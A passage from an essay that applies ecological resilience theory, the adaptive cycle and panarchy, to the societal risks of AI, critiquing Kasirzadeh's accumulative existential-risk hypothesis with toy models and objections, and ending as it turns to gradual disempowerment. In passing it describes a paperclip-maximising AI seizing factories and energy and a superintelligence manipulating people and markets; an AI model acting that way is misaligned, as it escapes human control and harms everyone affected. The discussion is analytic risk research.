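Brand and Jax (2007), in a paper that appears in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, object to the word itself, calling resilience a "two-faced concept". Some researchers use it to describe how an ecosystem behaves, while others use it in a wide, vague sense that covers societies, policies and goals. A word used in the second way is called a boundary object, because people in different fields can use it to work together without agreeing on exactly what it means.

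Brand and Jax would keep the vague use of resilience, because boundary objects can help as well as hinder scientific progress and political success. They propose that resilience as a descriptive term should have a clear definition that researchers can apply, and they suggest calling it "ecological resilience" when the system is an ecosystem. As a boundary object, it should encourage researchers from different disciplines to work together.

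Walker and colleagues are more relaxed about the vagueness. They group resilience with "justice" and "wellbeing", and think very narrow definitions can do more harm than good. They don't recommend measuring the width of a basin, its resistance and the distance to its edge separately, because these depend on one another, but they believe people can make useful qualitative judgements about each.

The division of labour seems the better guide for claims about AI. A vague word may be enough to get ecologists, editors and AI researchers to discuss whether institutions are losing the ability to repair themselves. But someone who says that AI has already reduced a society's adaptive capacity is making a factual claim and needs a particular kind of evidence, such as reforms that now take longer to agree or fewer people who know how to carry them out. A falling number of reviewers would not be enough,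 because all four societies in the model can lose reviewers and they differ only in their ability to respond.

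## The adaptive cycle and panarchy

In the model of four societies, the analyst chooses how much each one repairs, so the model can't explain why a society would lose its ability to respond. Holling proposed an explanation in 1986, which he called the adaptive cycle. A system that grows successfully also becomes rigid, he argued, until some disturbance breaks it up and frees the material for a new start. Holling introduced the idea to other scientists in a 2001 article, and he and Lance Gunderson extended it in their 2002 book *Panarchy*. Researchers have since applied it to archaeological periods, financial crises and traffic jams.

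### A forest in four phases

Holling (2004), in *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds*, describes the cycle in a forest. Fast-growing pioneer plants take over open ground after a fire. This is the growth phase. Over a century or more, larger and slower species replace them, wood and nutrients build up, and the forest changes less and less. This is conservation. Then a fire, a storm or an outbreak of pests kills most of the trees and quickly frees what they had stored, which is release. In the last phase, reorganisation, the soil captures some of the nutrients and pioneer plants begin to colonise the ground again. (Ecologists label the four phases r, K, Ω and α.)

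Growth and conservation are slow and fairly predictable, while release and reorganisation are supposed to be fast and unpredictable. Novelty can build up for decades during the slow phases with little effect. A seed in the soil of a dense forest, for example, may get no light until the big trees fall. The next forest therefore depends partly on which seeds happened to be in the soil, and it may or may not resemble the old one.

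The cycle's length depends on its slowest parts. In Florida's Everglades, vegetation takes about 50 years to go from open pond to dense sawgrass, which then burns. The whole sequence depends on the peat underneath, which takes hundreds of years to build up.

### Potential, connectedness and resilience

Gunderson and Holling located the phases along three axes:

- Potential is the stock of resources that a system can draw on, such as the nutrients in a forest or the skills and knowledge in an economy.
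- Connectedness is how tightly the parts of a system depend on one another, and so how far its internal links control what happens in it.
- Resilience here means ecological resilience, or basin size.

| | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Low | Low | High |
| Conservation | High | High | Low |
| Release | Low | High, then falling | Low |
| Reorganisation | High | Low | High |
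| Poverty trap | Low | Low | Low |
| Rigidity trap | High | High | High |

Not everyone accepts these values. *The adaptive cycle* (Sundstrom and Allen, 2019) reproduces a later version of the diagram in which resilience doesn't rise at the end of release. That seems more realistic for a burnt hillside, where one heavy rainstorm could wash away the soil.

The most important claim is that resilience falls as connectedness rises. A simple model of fire shows one reason. Suppose each burning stand of trees can set fire to four others, each with probability p. In a young forest with little fuel, p might be 0.1, and a fire that starts in one stand burns fewer than two stands on average. (The average is 1/(1 − 4p), and the values of p are invented.) At p = 0.2 the average is five stands, and at 0.24 it is 25. Above 0.25, some fires keep spreading for as long as there are trees to burn, and at p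 = 0.3 about 40% of them do. The forest's vulnerability therefore increases suddenly even though its timber grows steadily.

Tight connections also leave a system with fewer ways to respond. *Modeling social resilience* (2023), a review of mathematical models, quotes the argument that a loosely connected system can vary over a wide range of states, while a tightly organised one has few options. Holling thought this happens in rich economies, where people build more links to protect their wealth and have little time or money left for alternatives. They may see that change is needed but be unable to agree on it.

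### Two kinds of trap

A system can also stop moving through the cycle. In a poverty trap, it has too few resources, links and reserves to start growing again, and each shortage makes the others worse. Holling describes societies that collapsed so completely that people had only their families to support them. In *Panarchy*, a review with the same main title as the book, Rocha, Luvuno and colleagues (2020) note that economists have studied poverty traps since the 1950s and can now tell which interventions are likely to reduce poverty. This part of the model therefore has better evidence than the rest, but that evidence came from economics rather than from work on the model.

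In a rigidity trap, all three properties are high. The system has plenty of resources but little room for experiment, and it is strong enough that nothing forces it to change. The review's examples are places where people have spent heavily to replace natural resilience with levees, flood barriers or pesticides.

In theory, a rigidity trap differs from late conservation only in having high resilience, but in practice the two would be hard to tell apart. Without an exceptional flood, a town behind a levee looks secure whether the levee has made it resilient or only hidden its vulnerability. Holling warned that people are good at preserving institutions that need to change, and that the longer a system stays locked in, the bigger its collapse will be. If he was right, many systems that look like rigidity traps are in late conservation and haven't collapsed yet.

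### Cycles inside larger cycles

A pine needle lasts a few years, a tree perhaps a century and a forest much longer. Panarchy is the idea that each of these levels goes through its own adaptive cycle at its own speed and affects the others. Holling and his colleagues made up the word from Pan, the Greek god of nature, and "hierarchy".

Gunderson and Holling called the upward effect "revolt". A small, fast crisis spreads to a larger, slower level, as when a fire in the undergrowth climbs into the treetops and burns the whole forest. They called the downward effect "remember", in which a larger, slower level supplies what a smaller one needs to rebuild. A burnt patch regrows from the seeds of the forest around it, and a journal whose editors all resign can start again because its discipline still has people who know how to review.

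Sundstrom and Allen say that a revolt is most likely when the larger level is itself in the conservation phase and the smaller cycles are synchronized. Suppose ten patches of forest are each dry enough to burn 10% of the time. If they dry out independently, five or more are dry at once only 0.16% of the time, but if they all dry out in the same droughts, all ten are dry at once 10% of the time.

Preventing every small collapse can therefore be a mistake. Sundstrom and Allen cite an argument that frequent small fires protect a forest, because each one removes fuel that a larger fire would need. Remembering fails if a fire burns the whole region, because no forest is left nearby to supply the seeds.

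### Has anyone found the cycle?

The book *Panarchy* had more than 7,200 citations when Rocha and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used it. They used software to sort 2,177 documents by topic and read about forty highly cited papers closely. Of those papers, 81% used the adaptive cycle, but roughly half were purely conceptual or used panarchy only as a metaphor. Of the 22 empirical cases, 17 dealt with regions and only one with a whole country, and 77% used qualitative methods, generally to interpret history. The reviewers acknowledge that the sample may reflect their own interests, but it covers the work that other researchers cite most.

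They concluded that researchers still lack the theory and methods to tell which phase a system is in or how likely it is to enter the next one. They described panarchy as "not a predictive tool".

Sundstrom and Allen argue the opposite, that adaptive cycles are real and occur in all complex systems that adapt. They collect similar patterns from many fields. Large companies, for example, often dominate for decades and then fail, and in one simulated ecosystem the changing links between species drove both growth and collapse. But they concede that there is little evidence of the cycle in real data. Growth followed by collapse is also too common a pattern to show that the cycle is real. A company ruined by its own rigidity fits it, and so does one ruined by a new competitor or a war. The adaptive cycle's distinctive claim is that growing connectedness makes collapse more likely, and a history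 of rise and fall doesn't test that.

zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, tried to measure all three axes from data. For each pair of parts in a system, they estimated how much the past of one part helps to predict the next value of the other, beyond what the other's own past already reveals. This quantity is the transfer entropy, T(i→j). It gives a network of one-way links. If T is the total of all the transfers, out(i) is everything that leaves part i, and in(j) is everything that arrives at part j, then

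potential = −Σ T(i→j) · log[T(i→j) / T]

connectedness = Σ T(i→j) · log[T(i→j) · T / (out(i) · in(j))]

Resilience is the smallest non-zero real part among the eigenvalues of two matrices that describe how firmly the network holds together.

For example, suppose a system has four parts and a total transfer of 1. With logarithms to base 2, potential is 3.6, connectedness 0.4 and resilience 16 if every part informs the other three equally. If the parts form a ring, in which each informs only the next, potential is 2, connectedness 2 and resilience 4. The ring has fewer links but is more "connected", because connectedness in this sense depends on how strictly the system channels its signals as well as on how strong they are. The ring is less resilient because each part relies on a single source.

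zu Castell and Schrenk first tried the measures on a simulated community of organisms. Connectedness peaked when resilience dropped, and the other way round, which they took as a sign that the measures captured the cycle. But some of this opposition comes from their formulas. In calculating resilience, they divide by the largest transfer in the network. If every transfer doubles and the pattern stays the same, potential and connectedness double and resilience automatically halves. The two would move in opposite directions in any system whose links grew stronger and weaker together, whether or not it was becoming easier to disrupt.

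They then studied Germany, Greece and Italy around the euro crisis, using 19 yearly figures such as exports, household spending and road freight. In Germany, potential and connectedness fell in 2010–11, recovered until 2013 and fell again, which they read as a complete cycle. The Greek economy also seemed to enter a growth phase in 2011, just as investors were losing trust in the government's bonds. Zu Castell and Schrenk attribute this to support from other European countries. The data are thin for such conclusions, because 19 variables have 342 possible one-way links, and they estimated these from at most 12 yearly values per variable, filling in extra points by interpolation.

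The third case was a plot of 39 plant species in Kansas, which experimenters burned in the springs of 2008, 2011 and 2014. Potential and connectedness broke down in 2013, a year before the last fire, and resilience didn't show the recovery expected from the cycle. Zu Castell and Schrenk point to a drought and to the poor drought tolerance of the most central species at the time. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

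Zu Castell and Schrenk conclude that their results support the adaptive cycle in general, but they could not confirm that release and reorganisation are shorter than growth and conservation, which is one of the few specific claims the model makes about timing. *Modeling social resilience*, published three years later, still says that nobody has found adaptive cycles empirically. It ignores their attempt, but their evidence isn't strong enough to overturn that claim.

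Better tests will take a long time. Critics once looked for several stable states in nature using 45 years of budworm counts and found none. Holling replied that the speed of that system depends on its trees and a normal boom and bust takes 40 to 60 years, so a fair test would need perhaps 150 years. By the same standard, a test on an institution would need records of several of its cycles, and many institutions have not existed long enough to complete one.

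### A list of questions

The adaptive cycle is hard to refute because it allows for so many exceptions. Sundstrom and Allen stress that systems need not move through its phases in a fixed order. A system can also get trapped, and an analyst who can't find the expected phase at one level can look for it at another.

In 2004 Holling thought that the world of nations had entered the back loop of release and reorganisation, beginning with the fall of the Berlin Wall. In 2006 he described American politics as being in the destructive part of the mature phase, and wondered whether that November's elections hinted at renewal. Both readings could be right, because a country and the world are different levels and can be in different phases. But neither would have helped anyone in 2006 predict what would happen next.

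The adaptive cycle is more useful as a list of questions. Someone using it to examine an institution would ask what resources it has stored, how far a failure in one part would spread, which small failures it no longer allows, and who could help rebuild it. These questions have factual answers and are worth asking even for someone who doubts the cycle.

### Is AI pushing institutions into late conservation?

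In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue that most organisations use AI to speed up tasks within workflows designed before AI existed. They don't mention the adaptive cycle, but one could infer from their account that AI is pushing institutions into late conservation. A journal that uses AI to choose reviewers, check references and draft decision letters gets faster at its old procedure. It also has more invested in that procedure, and the procedure's parts depend more closely on one another.

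The same facts allow a different reading. Rothschild and colleagues expect a later stage, "reconstruction", in which people rebuild workflows and markets around tasks delegated to machines. Rebuilding takes time because it requires trust, accountability rules, compatible data and incentives, and productivity may fall before it rises. On their account, institutions could reorganise without collapsing first, and today's faster workflows would be an early step in growth. Nobody can yet tell which reading is right, which is the problem Rocha and colleagues identified.

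The idea that success can use up the means of renewal has more direct support. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) argues that generative AI can improve what each firm produces while reducing variety across the whole field. No single firm would see a reason to stop, because its own results are getting better. In terms of the adaptive cycle, this would be rising efficiency and shrinking novelty, though that is again an inference.

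AI could also add to the stock. *Serendipity with Generative AI* (2026) proposes using language models to extract reusable pieces of knowledge from what an organisation already has, so that people can combine them in new ways. In panarchy's terms, this would improve the organisation's ability to remember. Its value depends, though, on whether people come to trust the recommendations, which the paper leaves open.

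Much then depends on whether the memory stays separate from whatever might fail. An essay published in January by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) described AI as becoming the infrastructure through which institutions perceive reality and act on it. It also argued that resilience relies more on strong legal and civic institutions than on individual strengths. If those institutions come to depend on the same AI systems as the organisations they are meant to help, a single failure could disable both the smaller level and the larger one that should help it rebuild.

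People's skills are a memory of this kind, and they disappear slowly. Suppose a field hands its reviewing to AI and stops training human reviewers. If careers last 30 years and reviewers' ages are evenly spread, five-sixths of today's trained reviewers are still working after five years, but only a sixth after 25. A breakdown in year 5 would be disruptive, but the field could go back to human review. In year 25 it would have to rebuild most of its capacity for human review, even if the AI had worked perfectly until then.

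### Does anything good have to follow?

Holling did not think the renewal that follows collapse in the adaptive cycle was sure to be good, though the sequence can sound reassuring. He wrote that individuals have the most influence during the back loop, and that a Gandhi or a Hitler can then use that influence "for great good or great ill".

An article about AI in the online law and national security publication Lawfare retells an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book *Why Nations Fail*. When the plague made workers scarce in medieval Europe, their pay began to rise. Lords in Eastern Europe had enough power to cap it, and serfdom grew stronger there. Western lords lacked that power, and feudalism weakened. The same shock had opposite results because institutions already differed slightly. The Lawfare article suggests that AI may be a similar shock, in which case the balance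 of power before a crisis matters more than the crisis itself.

Renewal may also happen somewhere else. Holling helped build several research institutes that flourished and then became rigid, and one closed despite its successes. Their ideas survived elsewhere, and he concluded that this is what usually happens. Sundstrom and Allen note that a failed company rarely returns, and that start-ups or former rivals usually take its place. This may suit an economy, but it does little for a town whose only newspaper has closed. If a failure affected every country at once, renewal could not come from elsewhere.

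Sometimes nothing follows a collapse. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* (Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues, 2021) models a small artificial society, based on the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies collapse under the burden of their own complexity. The society has 400 members, all labourers at first. Whenever a shock cuts output below what the society needs, one labourer becomes an administrator. Administrators produce nothing themselves but make the labourers they are connected to more productive. If N labourers all have an administrator, their output in a good year is N^1.05.

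With no administrators, the 400 labourers produce 400 units. If 20 administrators are enough to reach everyone, the other 380 produce about 511. With 100 administrators, the remaining 300 produce 399, less than with none. After each shortage the society appoints another administrator, which makes the next shortage more likely, until no labourers are left. The society can't start again because administrators never go back to labouring. When Schunck and colleagues let members switch roles at random, at a rate of about one per time step, the society could last longer. The model is deliberately simple and they didn't fit it to any real society, but it shows how a collapse can leave a society without the people it needs to recover.

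The other main result of *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* is a reason not to welcome collapse as a cure for uniformity. A disruption helps an industry that has run out of variety, because firms start searching for new approaches again. In an industry whose varied knowledge is still useful, the same disruption destroys more than the new search recovers. Even after a complete disruption removes about half its advantage, the diverse industry finishes ahead of a uniform industry that was never disrupted.

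## The argument that AI harms add up until society collapses

Kasirzadeh (2024) thinks AI could gradually cause a collapse from which society cannot recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to thrive. On the "decisive" route, one extremely capable AI system causes the catastrophe abruptly. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that takes over factories, energy and computers to make as many paperclips as it can, and becomes harder to stop with everything it acquires.

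In the "accumulative" scenario, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that gradually weaken "systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does.

### From scattered harms to a general weakness

In the accumulative route, disruptions come from many separate sources. For example, a fault in one model might spread to the systems that rely on it, or corrupted data might spoil every model trained on it. Ordinary AI systems mostly affect the organisations around them, so the damage spreads along some connections and not others, whereas a superintelligence could reach every important system. Disruptions from different sources then make one another worse. As they accumulate, society gets worse at correcting itself, and a new disruption becomes more likely to add to the instability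 than to fade.

Kasirzadeh follows this process through three social subsystems, which are parts of society with their own functions and rules:

- In the economy, AI could replace routine office work while the gains go mainly to people who already have the resources to adapt. Automated trading could also carry a shock through financial markets.
- In politics, governments could use AI to watch their citizens. When citizens resist, governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.
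- In the military, uses of AI could change both the balance of power between states and the kinds of AI that they choose to develop.

Changes in one subsystem affect the others. Most of her examples of how a small failure spreads come from outside AI, such as a power station breakdown that overloads the rest of the grid, or a trading error that sets off a chain of automatic orders.

### The perfect storm of 2040

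She illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement.

In one scenario for 2040, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of daily life. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack smart refrigerators and mirrors to steal identities, and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they might be watched. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one. Politicians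 have proposed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, but companies have resisted the taxes that would fund it.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

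Kasirzadeh invented the figures in her scenario, which describes how a collapse might happen. She says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but she doesn't estimate the probability of either.

The choice of trigger also makes the scenario less useful as an illustration. Elsewhere in the paper, Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could be enough once society has become fragile. A simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is not modest, and would probably do terrible damage even to a society that trusted its government and had no mass unemployment. To see what the earlier harms contributed, we would have to ask whether that healthier society would recover from the same attack. The scenario suggests that it would, since distrust and poor coordination prevent recovery in 2040, but she doesn't make the comparison.

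### Resilience without a definition

Kasirzadeh defines risk, existential risk and a system, but she never defines resilience, although the hypothesis depends on it. Her text contains traces of all three meanings:

- Ecological resilience fits her main claim best. A trigger that tips a weakened society into irreversible collapse requires a basin of attraction, a threshold at its edge, and some lasting condition on the other side.
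- Engineering resilience appears in her graph of how the danger grows. The line for the accumulative route zigzags upwards, and a footnote explains that the dips represent possible "local recoveries".
- Adaptive capacity is one way to understand the "capacity for self-correction" that she expects to diminish, and the ability of governments to coordinate their response, which fails in the scenario.

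The paper also uses "threshold" in more than one sense. When she discusses tipping points, she means a level beyond which a system changes abruptly. But in a footnote on how to set critical thresholds for AI's social risks, she recommends using risk assessment, historical precedents, expert consensus and regular updating. A regulator might choose a pollution limit in the same way. Experts can agree on a safe limit without knowing where a tipping point is, or whether one exists. She leaves the values of the thresholds to other work, and there is still little evidence that whole societies have tipping points.

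In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a clearer example of what Kasirzadeh may have in mind. After decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. The banking system still withstood shocks because a bank that ran short could borrow from others, but eventually reserves fell so low that this no longer worked.

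Suppose there are ten banks, and once a year the customers of one of them withdraw 50 units of cash. If each bank holds 20 units, that bank can borrow the other 30 and pay. If each holds six, it can still borrow enough. If each holds four, all ten together have only 40, and the bank fails. If reserves shrink gradually over the years, no bank fails until the total drops below 50, even though the system's ability to absorb a shock has been falling the whole time. This is a loss of ecological resilience, and cash reserves are the slow variable. An investigator could detect it by measuring reserves before any bank fails.

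*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) borrows Kasirzadeh's definition for a different argument. It describes "gradual loss of control" in nearly her words, including the critical event that triggers a catastrophe. But in its worked example, AI takes over people's jobs until they can't afford to live, which could happen steadily, without a trigger or a threshold.

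### Why accumulation is not enough

It may seem obvious that harms which keep coming must eventually bring a society down, but it isn't true if the society recovers between them. Suppose AI causes one disruption a year, and each takes 10 points off how well society works, on a scale where 100 is normal. Between disruptions society recovers at the rate λ. If D is the loss just after one disruption, the loss just after the next is

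D(next) = D · e^(−λ) + 10

With λ = 0.8, about 45% of any loss remains a year later. The loss after each disruption goes from 10 points to 14.5, 16.5 and 17.4, and it levels off at

10 / (1 − e^(−λ)) = 18 points

With λ = 0.2, about 82% of a loss remains after a year, and the total loss levels off at 55 points. Society is then in a miserable state but doesn't collapse. It regains more points each year as the loss grows, until it regains the full 10 between disruptions. If the disruptions stopped, it would return to normal.

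Suppose society can't recover once its loss passes a threshold of 40 points. The slowly recovering society's loss after each disruption is 10, 18, 25, 30, 35, 39 and 42 points, so the seventh disruption causes a collapse. That disruption is no larger than the first, which fits Kasirzadeh's claim that a modest event could be enough. The society with λ = 0.8 never gets halfway to the threshold.

Collapse therefore requires both slow recovery and a limited basin, and the smaller the basin, the faster society must recover to avoid collapse. With the threshold at 40, society collapses if λ is below about 0.29, a return time of more than about three and a half years. With the threshold at 15, even the society with λ = 0.8 collapses at the third disruption.

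### When the disruptions weaken resilience itself

In these examples the losses add up, but λ and the threshold stay where they are. Kasirzadeh's definition goes further, since she says the disruptions weaken resilience itself. That could mean that recovery slows, that the basin shrinks, or both. Suppose society starts with λ = 0.8 and a threshold of 40, which would keep it safe indefinitely if nothing changed:

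| Change each year | Disruption that causes collapse |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| λ falls by 0.05 | 15th |
| Threshold falls by 2 points | 12th |
| Both | 9th |

If only λ falls, the loss after the tenth disruption is still 27 points, but recoveries have slowed measurably, to half their original speed. If only the threshold falls, society recovers from the eleventh disruption as quickly as from the first. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis allows for either, and a researcher testing it would need to know which one to look for.

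### Recovery that weakens near the threshold

The calculation assumes that recovery is linear, so that society makes good the same share of its loss however large the loss is. This is a simplification. The earlier equation for a journal's growing queue avoids it, and with a threshold of 40 points that equation becomes

dD/dt = −0.8 · D · (1 − D/40)

This society still recovers from small losses at the rate λ = 0.8, but it can recover at most 8 points a year, when the loss is 20 points. Disruptions that remove 10 points a year are more than it can repair, and the eleventh disruption causes collapse. In the linear calculation, the same society's loss stayed at a safe 18 points indefinitely. To survive, it would need a λ slightly above 1, rather than the 0.29 given by the linear calculation.

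Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues studied this kind of repeated shock in a model fishery in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics* (2018). Without fishing, the stock settles at 100 kilotonnes, and it dies out if it falls below 20. If boats take 12 kilotonnes every three months, the stock settles into a cycle between about 73 and 85. If they take 40 kilotonnes every ten months, it collapses, although both catches average 48 kilotonnes a year. The total amount of harm is therefore a poor guide to the danger, since the stock in this model survives frequent small losses but not rarer, larger ones that add up to the same amount.

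But the small losses make the stock more fragile. Without fishing, it could survive a sudden loss of just under 80 kilotonnes. With regular catches of 12 kilotonnes, the threshold rises from 20 to 54 kilotonnes, and an extra loss of 35 is enough to destroy the stock if the fishing continues. The fish themselves are the same, but the regular catches use up growth that would otherwise help the stock recover from a sudden loss.

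This is probably the best possible mathematical support for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. A society that copes year after year with fraud, disinformation and layoffs could look stable yet collapse after a shock it would once have survived. The argument still assumes that a threshold for collapse exists.

Meyer and colleagues also compared two fish stocks with the same threshold and the same return time after small losses. One grew more slowly at intermediate sizes, so it could withstand only smaller or less frequent catches. Correct measurements of engineering and ecological resilience would not have shown this difference.

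The collapse follows from the 40-point threshold, which is an assumption. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) instead derives a threshold from a model of how people and organisations learn. In this model, people and organisations stay able to adapt by exploring, and AI assistance can replace exploration. As long as enough exploration continues, there are two stable states, one with high ability and one with none, and a threshold between them. If AI assistance passes a critical level, the high state disappears. The harm reverses if AI leads people to explore more. The model includes a feedback that could create a threshold, but experiments are needed to test whether people really lose and regain abilities in this way.

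### Do disruptions weaken a society or train it?

Evidence from prehistory weighs against this argument. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites as a rough index of how many people lived in a region. It identified 154 periods of decline in 16 regions over 30,000 years, and measured how deep each decline was and how well the population had recovered by its end. Populations with more frequent declines tended to have shallower ones and recover better, though the link was stronger for depth than for recovery. Farmers and herders suffered more declines than people who lived in other ways, which may have given them more practice at coping.

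If this pattern also holds for AI, a run of smaller disruptions could leave society better prepared for a large one. But the median decline lasted 98 years, which gave people generations to change how they lived, whereas AI could cause new disruptions every few months. The record may also favour survivors, since a people that disappeared early couldn't have later declines. And Riris and colleagues use "resilience" to mean recovery, so their results don't show where any population's threshold was.

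A more basic difference is that several of the harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario, such as disinformation and self-censorship, would damage people's ability to notice and discuss problems. A drought kills crops but leaves people able to notice it, discuss it and plant something else. Experience with droughts is therefore weak evidence about harms that reduce adaptive capacity.

### Two objections and her replies

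Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere. Her example is COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. Most economies recovered, and vaccines spread through the same connections as the virus. Her argument is stronger if every country collapses at once, so that no help can come from outside. Even then, she would need to explain why the survivors couldn't rebuild over several centuries, since an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

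The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many small disruptions. She replies that this complexity is an advantage because it encourages researchers to monitor how harms interact and to look for thresholds and early warning signals. She adds that a simple model such as the paperclip machine leaves out how AI interacts with society, and recommends computer simulations to refine the hypothesis.

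Even if the hypothesis is realistic, no obvious observation would currently show it to be false, because a society that is coping well might not have reached its threshold yet. The early warning signals she hopes for mostly did no better than chance in O'Brien and colleagues' tests on lakes, and a simulation can't prove that a real threshold exists.

### Would people let it happen?

A third objection is that people wouldn't put up with decades of worsening harm. Jedlička makes this argument in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for describing societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, their scenarios include feedback that reinforces the harm but none that corrects it.

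He blames this on technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. He cites many historical counterexamples. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Industrialisation also gave rise to Marxism, which helped people organise and changed the society that Marx had described. Some people are already resisting AI. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on its use, and others have held hunger strikes or tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. Jedlička thinks later resistance could be stronger, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may find it easier to organise.

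He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost jobs or independence because of it. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its stronger tradition of protecting workers, may cope with job losses better than the United States. If so, the harms wouldn't accumulate everywhere at once, which weakens Kasirzadeh's reply that a modern collapse would be global.

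He even thinks the reaction could come before the technology, in what he calls a "social singularity". People who expect AI to transform the world may mobilise against it early enough to change its course, so predicting a catastrophe could help to prevent it.

Kasirzadeh does consider correcting feedback, so the charge that she includes only reinforcing feedback is too strong. She mentions the capacity for self-correction, allows for local recoveries, and asks in a footnote when correcting feedback might no longer contain an escalating process. In her scenario, though, resistance fails or makes things worse: citizens who resist surveillance get more of it, and the riots come only after the blackouts and add to the chaos. A fairer criticism is that she gives no reason why correcting feedback should always fail.

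A similar argument has long been common in debates about superintelligent AI. When an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about AI destroying humanity, he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that a superintelligence could manipulate people and markets to get what it needed. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis doesn't involve a superintelligence, so she needs another reason why people would fail to stop the process.

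Vredenburgh gives two reasons why society might not act in time. A system that is losing resilience may work normally until it reaches its tipping point, as the banks did, so no accident alarms the public early enough. Also, each decision to use AI somewhere adds only a tiny risk and brings a clear benefit, so a cautious official who judges the decisions one at a time may approve them all. These reasons work best for hidden damage. They don't explain why people would tolerate the mass unemployment and surveillance in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, which everyone could see.

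### Does resistance need trust?

A defender of the accumulative hypothesis could argue that even when harms are visible, AI makes them harder to resist. People who want to change a law or win a strike have to agree on what is wrong, trust one another and speak openly. Kasirzadeh cites research in Uganda and Zimbabwe on how surveillance leads people to censor themselves. If AI also fills the news with fabrications, people who object may be unable to find each other or agree on what to demand.

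But Jedlička's examples suggest that resistance can start without much trust or reliable information. The Luddites had little reason to trust the authorities, and distrust can motivate revolt. He also points out that false beliefs can move crowds. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. So AI could erode trust in institutions and shared information without making people passive.

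What matters for resilience is whether the resistance reduces the harm. Take the society with λ = 0.2 and a threshold of 40, using the linear calculation, which collapses at the seventh disruption if nobody resists. Suppose people respond to the loss they are still living with by making the next disruption smaller:

- If they reduce it by 0.1 points for every point of remaining loss, the total loss levels off at 38 and society survives.
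- If they reduce it by only 0.05 points, society collapses at the ninth disruption.
- If their resistance provokes a crackdown that adds 0.1 points instead, society collapses at the fifth.

A weak response can therefore prevent collapse, which supports Jedlička. But Kasirzadeh could be right even if AI didn't make people passive, because halving the effect of their resistance is enough to cause collapse here. Neither estimates how strong the response would be, or how much of it depends on trust.

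The type of trust probably matters too. A union needs its members to trust one another, but it can strike successfully even if they distrust the government and the newspapers. Passing and enforcing a law on AI takes wider agreement, including among people who gain from the technology. If AI weakens trust in public institutions but leaves unions, churches and neighbourhoods intact, people may still protest widely but achieve little reform.

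Poor information could also direct resistance at the wrong target. Jedlička notes that when companies cut jobs, the public's view of who is responsible may matter more than the real cause. People who blame AI for layoffs that came from bad management might win restrictions that save no jobs. If they blame immigrants for layoffs that AI did cause, their anger adds a new conflict without addressing the cause. In both cases people resist, but the corrective feedback Jedlička is counting on doesn't occur.

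Jedlička acknowledges that resistance can fail, since governments can suppress a revolt and come out stronger, delaying change for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias. Some societies escaped earlier technological traps, but that doesn't guarantee that ours will escape this one.

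## The argument that people lose control without any collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their say over the economy and public services even if AI improves in small steps and no AI system tries to seize power. Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, this one doesn't need a trigger that brings society down, because the economy could keep growing and public services could keep improving as it happened.

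Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But they think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these systems have never been able to work without people. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whatever its leaders want. If AI can do the work instead, that reason weakens, and voting and striking lose force too.

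### How the tie weakens

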